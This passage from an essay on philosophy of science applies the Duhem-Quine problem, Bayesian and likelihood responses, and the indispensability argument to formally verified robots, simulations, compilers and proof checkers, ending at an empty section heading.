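Quine concluded that people can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, even if this means claiming they hallucinated or amending the laws of logic. He also concluded that no statement is safe from revision. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement of the form "P or not P" is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

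Quine thought people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, so he did not expect them to start by revising logic. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will give up the belief that there are some and leave arithmetic alone. Quine and Hoare would both expect an engineer to do much the same after a collision, but they would explain her leaving arithmetic alone differently. Hoare would say that no collision could be relevant to it, while Quine would say that changing it would upset nearly everything else she believes.

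Duhem's and Quine's views differ considerably, though people often speak of a single Duhem–Quine thesis. Duhem confined his claim to physics, but his reasons for doing so are not very good. He granted that a physiologist who uses a thermometer takes a whole group of physical theories on trust, and that this differs little, logically, from the physicist's situation. Duhem also thought that evidence bears on a limited group of hypotheses, whereas Quine thought it bears on all of them. Gillies sides with Duhem on this point, because Adams and Le Verrier did not need to assume that bees make honey from nectar.

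However, Gillies sides with Quine on mathematics and logic. Duhem believed that common sense establishes Euclid's geometry, and that even palaeolithic hunters who drew reindeer knew enough to establish it, because they knew that a drawing can have the same shape as an animal without being the same size. Einstein then changed the geometry along with the physics. Gillies's case for including logic is weaker. He mentions that researchers in artificial intelligence use non-standard logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. But the people who design such a logic normally prove things about it with ordinary mathematics, so they have adopted a new description of everyday reasoning without giving up any of the old rules. It is also hard to include logic among the assumptions that a failed prediction might show to be false, because the three-step argument from the failed prediction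 to a false assumption itself relies on logic. The indispensability argument, which holds that the usefulness of mathematics in science is evidence that it is true, is a separate matter.

### A collision and a quiet year

The reasoning from the delivery robot's proof to a safe corridor uses all five claims. The engineer sees that the checker has accepted the proof. If the logic claim and the tool claim are true, the proof claim is true. If the model claim is also true, the real robot satisfies the specification, and if the intent claim is true as well, people get the behaviour they wanted. An unwanted collision therefore shows that at least one of the five claims is false.

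Several explanations would fit. The floor may have been wet, which would make the model claim false. Someone may have pushed a trolley into the robot's path, which would make the intent claim false because the specification covers only stationary obstacles. A bug in the checker may have let through a bad step. The engineer learned of the accident from a log, so there may even have been no collision, just a stuck bumper switch. Duhem would include the switch, the floor and the sensors among the possible sources of the error. Quine would add arithmetic, because the engineer could keep her belief about the brakes by denying that 1 + 2 = 3.

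Holism applies to success too. Suppose a year passes without a collision, although the engineers are wrong about two things. The brakes reach only 0.5 m/s² on the building's floors, half of what the proof assumes. And somebody has entered a wheel diameter of 20 cm in the controller when the wheels measure 15 cm, so the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when the controller registers 2 m/s. The longest stopping distance is then

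1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 m,

exactly as the theorem promises. The quiet year seems to support every part of the reasoning, including the two false beliefs. Then a careful technician corrects the wheel diameter. The robot now really does travel at 2 m/s, it needs 5 m to stop, and it hits a cupboard the same afternoon. The obvious suspect is the one thing that somebody has just put right.

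Jebeile and Barberousse make the general point that modellers can adjust a model until it fits the available data even when its hypotheses are questionable, so agreement with data is not enough to validate it. A holist draws a stronger conclusion about verification: a framework such as temporal logic with a model checker, or KeYmaera with its way of describing moving machines, is never tested on its own, only together with particular models, specifications, sensors and habits of measurement. On this view, evidence that a company's whole way of building robots works justifies the framework only as part of that whole. A record of safe operation would then not support the logic separately, and replacing any part would put the record in doubt, as the technician discovered.

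The holist view is a good guide to retesting a robot after a repair. It is harder to accept as a theory of evidence, because it seems to imply that a year without incidents supports the laws of logic as much as it supports assumptions about the robot's wheels. Bayesians reply that one observation can change the probabilities of different assumptions by very different amounts.

### Are simulations "sanctioned all at once"?

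The closest existing debate is about computer simulations. A model of the ocean or the atmosphere consists of equations for quantities that vary continuously, and a computer can usually solve them only approximately, by dividing space into cells and time into steps. If the results disagree with measurements, the equations may be wrong, or the computer may have solved the right equations badly. Engineers try to separate these possibilities in two steps. They first verify the program, which here means checking by any suitable method, including test runs, that it solves the equations accurately enough. Then they validate the model by comparing its results with observations.

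The philosopher Eric Winsberg denies that people can separate verification from validation for complicated simulations. Jebeile and Ardourel (2019) set out his argument in *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism*. When the equations are complex and non-linear (effects are not proportional to causes), modellers can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that their results are close to the exact solution. Climate modellers almost certainly cannot. They check instead that the simulation reproduces known solutions in simplified cases, resembles other simulations and, above all, fits real data. Winsberg concludes that simulation results are "sanctioned all at once", because these checks are evidence that the equations and the program together give usable results, but do not establish separately that the program solves the equations.

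According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that the problems of simulation divide cleanly into whether the model is appropriate, which also arises for models on paper, and whether the solution is correct, which is a mathematical question. For a verified robot, these correspond to the model claim and the proof claim. If Winsberg is right, simulation modellers can make the same distinction but often cannot gather evidence about each question separately.

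Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds an argument from adjustable parameters. Clouds depend on processes that range in scale from molecules to many kilometres. Climate models cannot represent all of these, so modellers use simpler formulas with adjustable numbers. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen such parameters, most with no clear physical meaning. To set the value for moisture uptake, for example, modellers hold the other values fixed and look at how the whole simulation behaves, perhaps at the average cloud cover over the tropics. Since every model contains gaps and bugs, the chosen values tend to compensate for errors elsewhere, and nobody can then judge the cloud scheme apart from the rest of the model.

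The robot with the wrong wheel diameter shows how this happens. Suppose the engineers never measured the braking directly and chose b to fit the stops they observed. With a delay of 0.5 s, the robot stops in 3 m when the controller registers 2 m/s. Solving 3 = 1 + 4/(2b) would give them b = 1 m/s², which is exactly what the theorem needs but twice the true value.

Lenhard begins with a Formula 1 team that performed badly in spring 2014. The team knew the engine's software was to blame but could not trace the problem to a particular setting. Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from the state of the whole patient, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Lenhard likewise thinks it is a mistake to picture a large simulation as clockwork.

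According to Jebeile and Ardourel, Lenhard also argues in the published version of his paper that modellers cannot finish verifying a simulation before they start validating it, because the program needs parameter values to run and modellers find good values by comparing results with data. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that modellers do go back and forth, but can verify the program again once they have settled the values, using arguments that don't rely on the data. This reply addresses the order of the steps but not errors that compensate for each other inside the model, since the engineers would not have learned anything about the wheels by checking the algebra that led to b = 1.

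Margaret Morrison replied to Winsberg in 2015 that verification has well-developed justifications of its own. One technique is to choose a solution first and build a problem around it. To test a program that solves u′ = −u, a programmer can pick u = sin t, which solves the altered equation u′ = −u + sin t + cos t, and check whether the program returns sin t for that equation. Other techniques estimate the size of the numerical errors. Morrison conceded that such estimates are difficult and that the two steps are not completely independent, but she thought Winsberg had exaggerated how much they depend on each other.

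Jebeile and Ardourel supply some of the mathematics that Morrison left out. A numerical method is consistent if the error it makes in a single step disappears as the steps shrink, and stable if the values it computes stay within a fixed bound. It is convergent if the error over the whole run disappears as the steps shrink. For linear finite-difference models, the Lax theorem guarantees that a method is convergent exactly when it is consistent and stable, and mathematicians can establish both properties without any data. This is a counterexample to the claim that verification always depends on validation. But Winsberg's doubts were about non-linear models, which the theorem does not cover. Even for a convergent method, a real run uses steps of some definite size, so its error need not disappear.

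### Checking a storm-surge model with Alloy

Jebeile and Ardourel's contribution is to bring in formal methods, which they say philosophers of science had neglected. A proof about a program does not rely on measurements or the program's past success, so it provides the kind of independent argument that Winsberg finds missing. They mention Astrée, a tool that automatically proved the absence of run-time errors in the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's main flight control software. An error of this kind led to the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when its software tried to convert a number into a 16-bit integer too small to hold it.

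Flight control software is not a simulation, so their argument depends more on their main case, a model called ADCIRC. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses it to study hurricane flooding, and planners use models like it to prepare evacuations. ADCIRC calculates the height and speed of water from wind, air pressure and the shape of the land and seabed, which it represents as a mesh of 1,224,714 elements. A badly formed mesh makes the results unreliable, however good the equations are.

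Baugh and Altuntas checked properties of such meshes with Alloy, a language for describing structures in logic, with an automatic analyser. The user states a property, and the analyser looks for violations in every case up to a size the user sets. One property was Euler's formula, by which corners minus edges plus triangles equals 1 for a connected mesh of triangles without holes. For example, three triangles in a row have five corners and seven edges, and 5 − 7 + 3 = 1. Another property was that no part of the mesh is attached to the rest by only a single corner. Alloy found no counterexample to this second property within the chosen size, in under a minute on a laptop. Baugh and Altuntas also checked the rule by which a triangle changes from dry to wet, and investigated whether a run on part of the mesh is equivalent to a full run.

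Jebeile and Ardourel infer from this case that formal methods can cope with complex, non-linear models and that complexity seems to set no limit to their use, but the case does not support so strong a conclusion. They say that Baugh and Altuntas verified ADCIRC "at least partially", and the verified part was mainly the mesh and the rules for handling it. Winsberg's worry was whether the calculated water levels are close to the true solution of the equations for moving water, and no check on the mesh can settle that. Alloy also searches only small meshes exhaustively, and a mesh of more than a million elements is far too large for it. People who use Alloy generally assume that if a design has a mistake, some small case will reveal it. This is reasonable, but it is an empirical assumption about the mistakes that designers make.

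Jebeile and Ardourel use a survey of 283 people who work with models and simulations, 151 of whom build them, to gauge how common formal methods are. Systematic trial and error was the most common way of verifying a model, at 35.8%, followed by formal methods at 21.2%. Formal verification was used for 30.5% of system dynamics models, which describe stocks and flows, but for 13.8% of agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Visual inspection was more common for agent-based models, at 38.7%. Modellers had submitted 11% of the formally verified models for accreditation by an outside body, compared with 1% of those they had checked by trial and error. Formal verification was more common in defence, healthcare and business than in science and engineering.

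Jebeile and Ardourel draw no definite general conclusion from the survey, and some respondents may have counted ordinary software tools as formal methods. The survey also recorded what modellers say they do, not whether they succeeded in separating verification from validation. Jebeile and Ardourel accept that Winsberg is right about climate science and some other fields. They conclude that simulations range from those in which people can separate the two steps to those in which they cannot, and that formal methods are moving more simulations towards the separable end. Winsberg granted in 2018 that the separation more or less works in some engineering, and mentioned engineers who consider it essential for simulations that assure the safety of nuclear weapons.

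### The suspects that remain

If formal methods did everything Jebeile and Ardourel hope for, modellers could always prove that their programs solve their equations. This would answer Winsberg's objection but hardly affect Duhem's, because nobody in Duhem's examples doubted the derivation. Arago and his opponents agreed that Newton's assumptions implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but they disagreed about which assumption to give up. Computers added another possible source of error, a derivation too long for anyone to check by hand. Formal methods can remove that source, but when a prediction fails, the modeller, like Duhem's physicist, must still decide which assumption to give up.

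After the delivery robot has a collision, an engineer with a machine-checked proof can likewise set the proof claim aside when looking for the fault, as long as she trusts the logic and the checker. Quine would say she could still revise any of these, though he would expect her to look at the brakes first. That leaves the model claim, which covers everything from the brakes to the processor. She cannot test any part of it without relying on something else, such as a gauge or the robot's log.

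She has one advantage over Duhem's physicist, because a delivery robot, like a watch, can be taken apart. She can remove the brakes and measure them on a test bench. Duhem would probably have called this an experiment of application, in which somebody uses accepted physics to measure a quantity, and he saw no logical difficulty in it. A holist can reply that the bench test has its own assumptions, for instance that the brakes grip a test drum as well as they grip the corridor floor. But these differ from her assumptions about the robot in the corridor, and a wrong wheel diameter in the controller would not affect the bench reading.

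## The view that evidence can single out the faulty part

An engineer who tests a robot's brakes on a bench hopes to learn only about the brakes. Duhem showed that logic alone can't justify this hope, but engineers also know roughly how often brakes, gauges and programs fail, and how likely each failure would be to cause what they saw. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of the problem from an epistemic form, in which people have extra information that can justify suspecting one assumption more than another. They think scientists solve problems of the epistemic kind every day. A holist can accept this and still ask where the extra information comes from.

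### Dorling and the moon

Jon Dorling published the best-known Bayesian answer in 1979, and Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, later worked out which of its numbers mattered. His example is the moon, which seems to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams, who also helped to predict Neptune, then found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the prediction. Yet astronomers hardly doubted Newton. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If the earth turns more slowly, the days get longer, and the moon appears to travel further in each one.)

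Many commentators had taken episodes like this as signs of dogmatism. Dorling replied that probability theory requires the astronomers' reaction. Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory, with a probability of 0.9 before the conflict came to light, and let H be the assumption about the earth's rotation, with a probability of 0.6. He treated the two as independent. Together they rule out the observed acceleration. If H is true and T is false, the observation has some very small probability ε, because almost none of the serious rivals to Newton's theory predicted such an effect either. If H is false, Dorling estimated that the observation is fifty times as likely. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the observation gives:

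- T and H both true: 0
- T true and H false: 0.9 × 0.4 × 50ε = 18ε
- T false and H true: 0.1 × 0.6 × ε = 0.06ε
- T and H both false: 0.1 × 0.4 × 50ε = 2ε

The total is 20.06ε. T's new probability is 18/20.06, or about 0.897, and H's is 0.06/20.06, or about 0.003. The value of ε doesn't affect these results because it cancels.

Dorling showed that T's higher starting probability matters less to its survival than one would expect. Even if T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while H falls to 0.067. Newton's theory is protected because its rivals did no better. Dorling contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer under capitalism. Most rival theories expected workers' living standards to rise, so when they did rise, Marx could not easily save his theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

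Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, objects that this reconstructs a verdict without justifying it. Swapping the numbers for T and H gives the opposite verdict from the same observation, so Duhem's problem becomes one of justifying the numbers. She also thinks that 0.003 reflects far too much confidence, because astronomers at that stage had only modest evidence for H and no separate evidence against it. In her view, they could say that they were not yet able to blame Newton's theory, but not that they had identified the faulty assumption.

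### One collision and several engineers

The same calculation works for the delivery robot. T now means that the logic, tools and proof are all sound, and A means that the braking assumption holds on site. An engineer gives T a probability of 0.999 and A a probability of 0.95, and treats them as independent. She puts the chance of a collision in a month at 0.0001 if both are true, 0.05 if exactly one is false and 0.1 if both are false. Then the robot has a collision.

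| Case | Prior probability | Chance of a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A true | 0.94905 | 0.0001 | 0.0000949 |
| T true, A false | 0.04995 | 0.05 | 0.0024975 |
| T false, A true | 0.00095 | 0.05 | 0.0000475 |
| T and A false | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.0000050 |

The products add up to 0.0026449. The two cases in which T is true account for 98.0% of this total, so the probability of T falls from 0.999 to about 0.980. The two cases in which A is true account for 5.4%, so the probability of A falls from 0.95 to about 0.054, and the engineer should check the brakes.

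A holist can reasonably reply that the engineer was confident in T because she trusted logic textbooks, other people's experience with the prover and her own training, and that this trust is part of the body of belief that the collision was supposed to test. The verdict may only reflect what she already thought. One way to check this is to vary the priors and keep everything else the same.

| Prior for T | Prior for A | T after the collision | A after the collision |
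|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.054 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.184 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.054 | 0.980 |

On these numbers, the holist is right. The engineer with the original priors thought A was 50 times as likely to be false as T before the collision, and about 48 times as likely afterwards, so the collision barely changed which one she should blame. An engineer who started with equal confidence in T and A would end with equal confidence in them, and one with the original priors reversed would rebuild the prover and leave the brakes alone.

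The problem is the figure of 0.05 for a collision when only T is false, which implies that a flaw in the logic, the tools or the proof is as dangerous as bad brakes. If a proof is faulty, the theorem may still be true, and anyone can check the 3 m stopping distance by hand. Suppose instead that such a flaw raises the chance of a collision only from 0.0001 to 0.0002 when the brakes are good, and adds nothing to the 0.05 when they are bad. An engineer who starts at 0.95 for both T and A then ends at 0.948 for T and 0.038 for A. The engineer who trusted the brakes more than the proof, at 0.999 against 0.95, ends at 0.68 for A and 0.92 for T, so even her confidence falls far more in A than in T. This illustrates Dorling's point about rivals, that T is protected because its being false would do little to explain the collision.

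The same change deals with an awkward consequence of holism, that a year without incidents supports logic as much as it supports the brakes. If the months are independent given T and A, a quiet year under the original figures nearly halves the first engineer's doubt about A and her doubt about T. Under the revised figures, it still nearly halves her doubt about A but leaves her probability for T at 0.999. Whether a quiet year is evidence for logic depends on how likely collisions would be if the logic were unsound, which Bayesian arithmetic alone doesn't determine.

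### Sober's tuberculosis test

In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Elliott Sober (2004) tries to answer the holists without using prior probabilities. He compares only how probable the observation is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption. He needs just one counterexample, because he is arguing against the claim that evidence never bears differently on two assumptions that jointly make a prediction.

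In his example, a man called Newman takes a tuberculosis test and the result is positive. Nobody knows whether the test kit came from a company in Madison or from one in Middleton. Both companies have tried their kits on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 people known not to have it, which gives these probabilities of a positive result:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
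| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The positive result favours tuberculosis by about 499 to 1 if the kit came from Madison, and by 198 to 1 if it came from Middleton. Which source it favours for the kit depends on whether Newman is ill. It very slightly favours Madison if he is ill, and favours Middleton by 5 to 2 if he is well. Someone who can't put a probability on Newman's being ill therefore learns a lot about whether he has tuberculosis, but nothing about where the kit came from.

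This refutes the claim that evidence can never bear differently on two assumptions, but it works because both candidate kits are accurate. If Newman might have used a third kit with its labels reversed, so that nearly everyone who is well tests positive, then whether the result favours tuberculosis depends on which kit he used. Sober grants that his list of alternative auxiliary assumptions is narrow and that his model of the test is open to question. A holist will add that the companies needed some other test to find 2,000 people whose condition they knew.

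Applied to the robot, the method supports the holist's reading of the first calculation. With the original figures, the collision favours "T is false" over "T is true" by 500 to 1 if A is true and by 2 to 1 if A is false. It favours "A is false" over "A is true" by the same ratios. The collision is therefore equally strong evidence against T and A, and any difference in their final probabilities came from the priors. To find out which is at fault, the engineer needs an observation whose probability depends on the brakes and not on the proof.

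A gauge reading of the robot's deceleration on the site's floor is such an observation. Suppose the reading is too low with a probability of 0.95 if A is false and 0.02 if A is true, whether or not the proof is sound. After the collision, the engineer who started with equal confidence in T and A assigns each a probability of 0.484. A low reading lowers the probability of A to 0.019 and raises that of T to 0.888, because bad brakes now explain the collision. The engineer with the reversed priors was still 98% sure of the brakes after the collision, but her confidence drops to 51% after one low reading and to 2% after a second. The last figure assumes that the two readings are independent, so she should use a different gauge the second time.

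Mayo thinks this is how scientists usually settle such disputes. When one set of measurements from the solar eclipse of 1919 disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of light, astronomers argued over whether a distorted mirror was to blame. Arthur Eddington's belief in Einstein's theory carried no weight in the argument and only made his opponents more suspicious. The evidence that counted was an analysis of the data showing that the mirror was at fault. Mayo argues that auxiliary assumptions need to be investigated separately, and that the results should not depend on anyone's opinion of the main theory.

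Holists can still object that the gauge needs its own assumptions. Sober answers that people can first try an instrument where they know the right result. Galileo pointed his telescope at distant buildings and ships, where he could check what it showed, before he pointed it at Jupiter. An engineer can likewise test her gauge on a vehicle with known brakes. The test doesn't remove every assumption, since the gauge might behave differently on the robot, but it replaces a general doubt about everything with a particular doubt that she can investigate.

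### Bug hunts in verified software

If the faulty part can be found in practice, people who look for faults in verified systems should be able to locate them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems run on several computers that keep copies of the same data, and they must give consistent answers even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with a tool that disturbed the network and the file system, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

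| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts incorrect programs when it runs with incompatible libraries |
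| Distributed protocol, the part the proofs were mainly about | 0 | None |

The shim-layer bugs count against the model claim, because the proofs assumed that the network, the disk and the code around them behaved better than they did. For example, Chapar's proof relied on an algorithm meant for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One Verdi bug arose in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The leading server had to build a list of everything a recovering server had missed, and with more than 500,000 missed requests it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof was still valid because it didn't cover memory use.

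The specification bugs belong to the intent claim, and one of them led to a disagreement about what people were entitled to expect from IronFleet. Its specification was supposed to guarantee linearizability, which roughly means that clients see the same results as if a single server had handled their requests one at a time. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification allowed duplicates, but replied that they had known this and that linearizability, as they understood it, did not exclude them. They added a comment to the code saying so. Testing could not settle the disagreement because everyone already agreed about what the program and the specification did.

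The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence, because the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and searched specifically for this kind. They also reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols. But the study was small, covering only three prototypes, and it excluded faults in operating systems, core verifiers and hardware, so finding none of those faults is no evidence that there are none. A more useful finding is that the bugs were where verified and unverified parts meet, typically in a few hundred lines of code. The researchers built testing tools for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

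A study of compilers gives stronger evidence about the verified part, because the same tests found faults elsewhere. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. When one compiler's output differed from the majority, they investigated it. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong translations without warning.

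CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning, was one of the 11. Csmith found six bugs of one kind in a part that the proof did not cover. One of them made a translated program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from the formal description of a processor. The description did not limit a number that had to fit into 16 bits, because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large, which it did.

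Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its middle end, the part that rearranges programs to make them faster. They had found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. Mayo would call this a severe test, because a middle end with the usual faults would very probably have failed it. The method had limits. For instance, Csmith's programs contained no text strings or floating-point numbers. The method could also miss an error that most of the compilers shared, although the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

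Six years without a fault is evidence for the logic, the prover and the proof together. It can't show how much each contributed, because an unsound prover that happened to accept a correct proof would have produced the same result. Both studies were better at locating faults than at showing which parts were responsible for a success. When Csmith exposed a wrong translation, the developers could trace the error to particular lines of code, but they had no comparable way to trace a correct translation.

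### Networks that round their numbers

A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies simple functions to the sums. Verifiers often treat these steps as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers usually do the arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000.

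Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to an obstacle signal x in one layer and subtracts it in the next, and the robot brakes if the result is at least 1. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove that the robot brakes whenever x is at least 1. But the robot's chip rounds, so x = 1 gives 0 and the robot drives on. If the chip combined the two large numbers before adding x, they would cancel and the result would be 1. The proof would therefore have to cover the order of the operations as well as the rounding.

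Few networks have weights as odd as these, but ordinary rounding errors can change the output when an input lies very close to the boundary between two outputs. At the start of the 2020s, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for such inputs and found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it would classify them correctly. They also constructed networks that misled another verifier. Random testing would probably have missed these cases, but an attacker has a reason to look for them.

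In such a case, an engineer can find out which claim has failed for many kinds of network by recalculating the output for the troublesome input without rounding, since every floating-point weight is also an exact fraction. If the exact output satisfies the specification, the theorem may well be true, and the fault lies in the assumption that the chip computes what the model describes. A better proof would then include a bound on the rounding errors. If the exact output violates the specification, the verifier has accepted a false statement, perhaps because it rounded its own numbers, and it needs repair.

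### Checking the checker

Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people find proofs. In designs such as Isabelle's, only a small kernel can declare something a theorem, and it does so only by applying the rules of the logic. A bug in the rest of the code may prevent a proof from being completed, but it can't make a false statement into a theorem. An engineer who suspects an error therefore has a few thousand lines to check instead of hundreds of thousands.

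Kernels have still had soundness bugs, which are mistakes that let them accept something false. The clearest demonstration is to get the kernel to accept a proof that 0 = 1. By itself, this shows only that the tool claim or the logic claim is false. To find out which, people can examine the steps or give the proof to an independently written checker. The kernel is at fault if any step breaks the rules of the logic; otherwise, the logic itself is inconsistent.

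Independent checking is also useful when nobody suspects a fault. Suppose each of two checkers accepts a certain kind of bad proof once in 1,000 times. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same bad proof once in a million times. But if one in ten of the first checker's mistakes comes from a misreading of the rules that the second checker's programmers also made, both accept a bad proof about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. These rates are invented, but Yang and colleagues mention an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared a substantial number of errors.

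Kernels also depend on the software around them. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could cause incorrect programs to be accepted. Fonseca and colleagues place the tool bugs in auxiliary code such as scripts, outside the core verifier, so a smaller kernel would probably not have helped. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a system designed to trust no component by default, but much remains trusted, including Isabelle's kernel, the program that turns Isabelle definitions into executable code, two compilers, the front end of a second verifier, the parsers that read the input, the code that prints the verdict and the people who review the specifications. The designers also exclude attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine.

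But engineers can test most of the items on this list separately. They can give a parser files whose meaning they already know, or compare its output with another parser's. They can give a checker thousands of proofs with deliberate mistakes and count how many it accepts. These tests don't involve a robot, so a puddle in the corridor can't affect the results.

### What can be tested separately

Engineers can therefore test the tool claim and check the proof claim separately, since rederiving the 3 m limit requires no information about brakes. Collisions are a poor way to investigate either claim. Engineers can look for a bug in a proof checker directly, whereas the bug would make a robot hit a cupboard only if it let through a false theorem, the theorem was false in a way that mattered, and the robot met the case in question.

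An engineer can test the model claim's listed assumptions separately, measuring speed, reaction delay and braking with different instruments. But the model claim also requires that nothing else matters to the proof's conclusion, and she has no definite alternative to compare that with. Sober raises the same difficulty about the hypothesis that Newton's theory is false. That hypothesis covers countless specific theories, and nobody can say how probable it makes an observation without deciding how much weight each theory deserves. The hypothesis that something outside the model causes collisions has the same problem, although an engineer can test for water, trolleys or rounding errors once someone has thought of them.

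The intent claim can be tested in a limited way. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the result still passes verification. For the delivery robot, an engineer could delete the instruction that applies the brakes. If the program still passed verification, the specification would not require braking, and she would have found a gap without waiting for an accident. But she must already know that the robot should brake. In the dispute about duplicate requests, the researchers' altered program showed what the specification allowed, but not whether that was a mistake.

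The logic claim is the hardest to test on its own. A contradiction derived entirely by the logic's own rules would count decisively against it, but supporting evidence is harder to find. Sober points out that when scientists compare two theories, both normally use the same mathematics, so the observations can favour one theory over the other without testing the mathematics. Similarly, an engineer comparing two hypotheses about a robot's brakes uses the same logic and arithmetic to derive a prediction from each, so the observations do not test the logic or the arithmetic.

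## Can practical success support logic and mathematics themselves?

Quine thought that arithmetic gains support from the success of the whole body of theory it belongs to, even if no measurement of, say, a robot's brakes tests the arithmetic behind it. If he was right, the success of a large fleet of verified robots would be evidence for the mathematics in their proofs as well as for the reliability of their brakes.

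### The indispensability argument

Quine and Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue that numbers, sets and functions exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the standard version:

1. We ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
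3. Therefore we ought to believe in mathematical entities.

Naturalism and confirmation holism support the first premise. Naturalism here means that philosophy has no standpoint above science from which to decide what exists, so we should believe *only* in what science needs. Holism holds that evidence for a theory is evidence for every part of it, including the mathematics, so we should believe in *all* of what science needs.

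An entity is dispensable to a theory only if the theory without it is still attractive, for example because it is simple and explains things. Being removable is not enough, because a theorem of William Craig implies that logicians can remove almost any kind of entity from a theory and keep the theory's observable consequences. For the delivery robot, the result might be an endless list of which speedometer readings go with which stopping points on the floor, which nobody would prefer to the formula d = vt + v²/(2b).

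For verified agents, the argument supports some parts of mathematics more than others. Real numbers appear in the explanation of why the robot stops within 3 m. Type theory, the formal system behind provers such as Lean, appears only in the explanation of why the engineer believed the theorem, and a prover based on set theory would have worked just as well for her. Temporal logic is easy to replace, because "always" can be written as "at every time t". So even if the argument is sound, the robot's success supports arithmetic much more than it supports the framework its designers used.

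Quine thought practical success could support only part of mathematics. He called higher set theory "mathematical recreation" and held that, because it has no physical applications, we have no reason to believe it.

Hartry Field rejected the second premise. He argued that mathematics can be useful without being true, as long as it is conservative. Mathematics is conservative, roughly, if adding it to a theory that doesn't mention mathematical objects yields no new conclusions about anything non-mathematical. He then rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. If Field is right, working robots are at most evidence that their mathematics is conservative. That would still be worth knowing, because inconsistent mathematics implies everything and so can't be conservative.

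### Mathematics that every rival shares

Sober also uses the point that rival theories normally share their mathematics to object to the indispensability argument. He argued in 1993 that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to its competitors, so the success of physics could support mathematics only if there were a competing theory that did not use mathematics.

The way scientists treat failed predictions fits Sober's argument. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres. Chemists conclude that volumes don't simply add when liquids mix, not that 1 + 1 is less than 2. If arithmetic can't lose support when a prediction fails, it is odd to say that it gains support when a prediction succeeds.

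Quine's account of why people don't revise arithmetic would apply to the chemists. The holists' best reply to Sober, though, is that the lack of a competitor may be temporary. For centuries every physical theory used Euclid's geometry, so by Sober's standard no measurement tested it. After mathematicians worked out other geometries, measurements of light and planets began to count as evidence against Euclid's.

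But those measurements counted against the claim that physical space is Euclidean, not against Euclid's theorems. Field's version of Newton's theory doesn't help the holist much either. It competes with the usual version and does without numbers, but it makes the same predictions, so no observation can favour the usual version over it. Physicists prefer the usual version because it is simpler. Holists count simplicity as a reason to believe a theory, but Sober can answer that this reason doesn't come from the observations.

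### Parts of a theory that scientists do not believe

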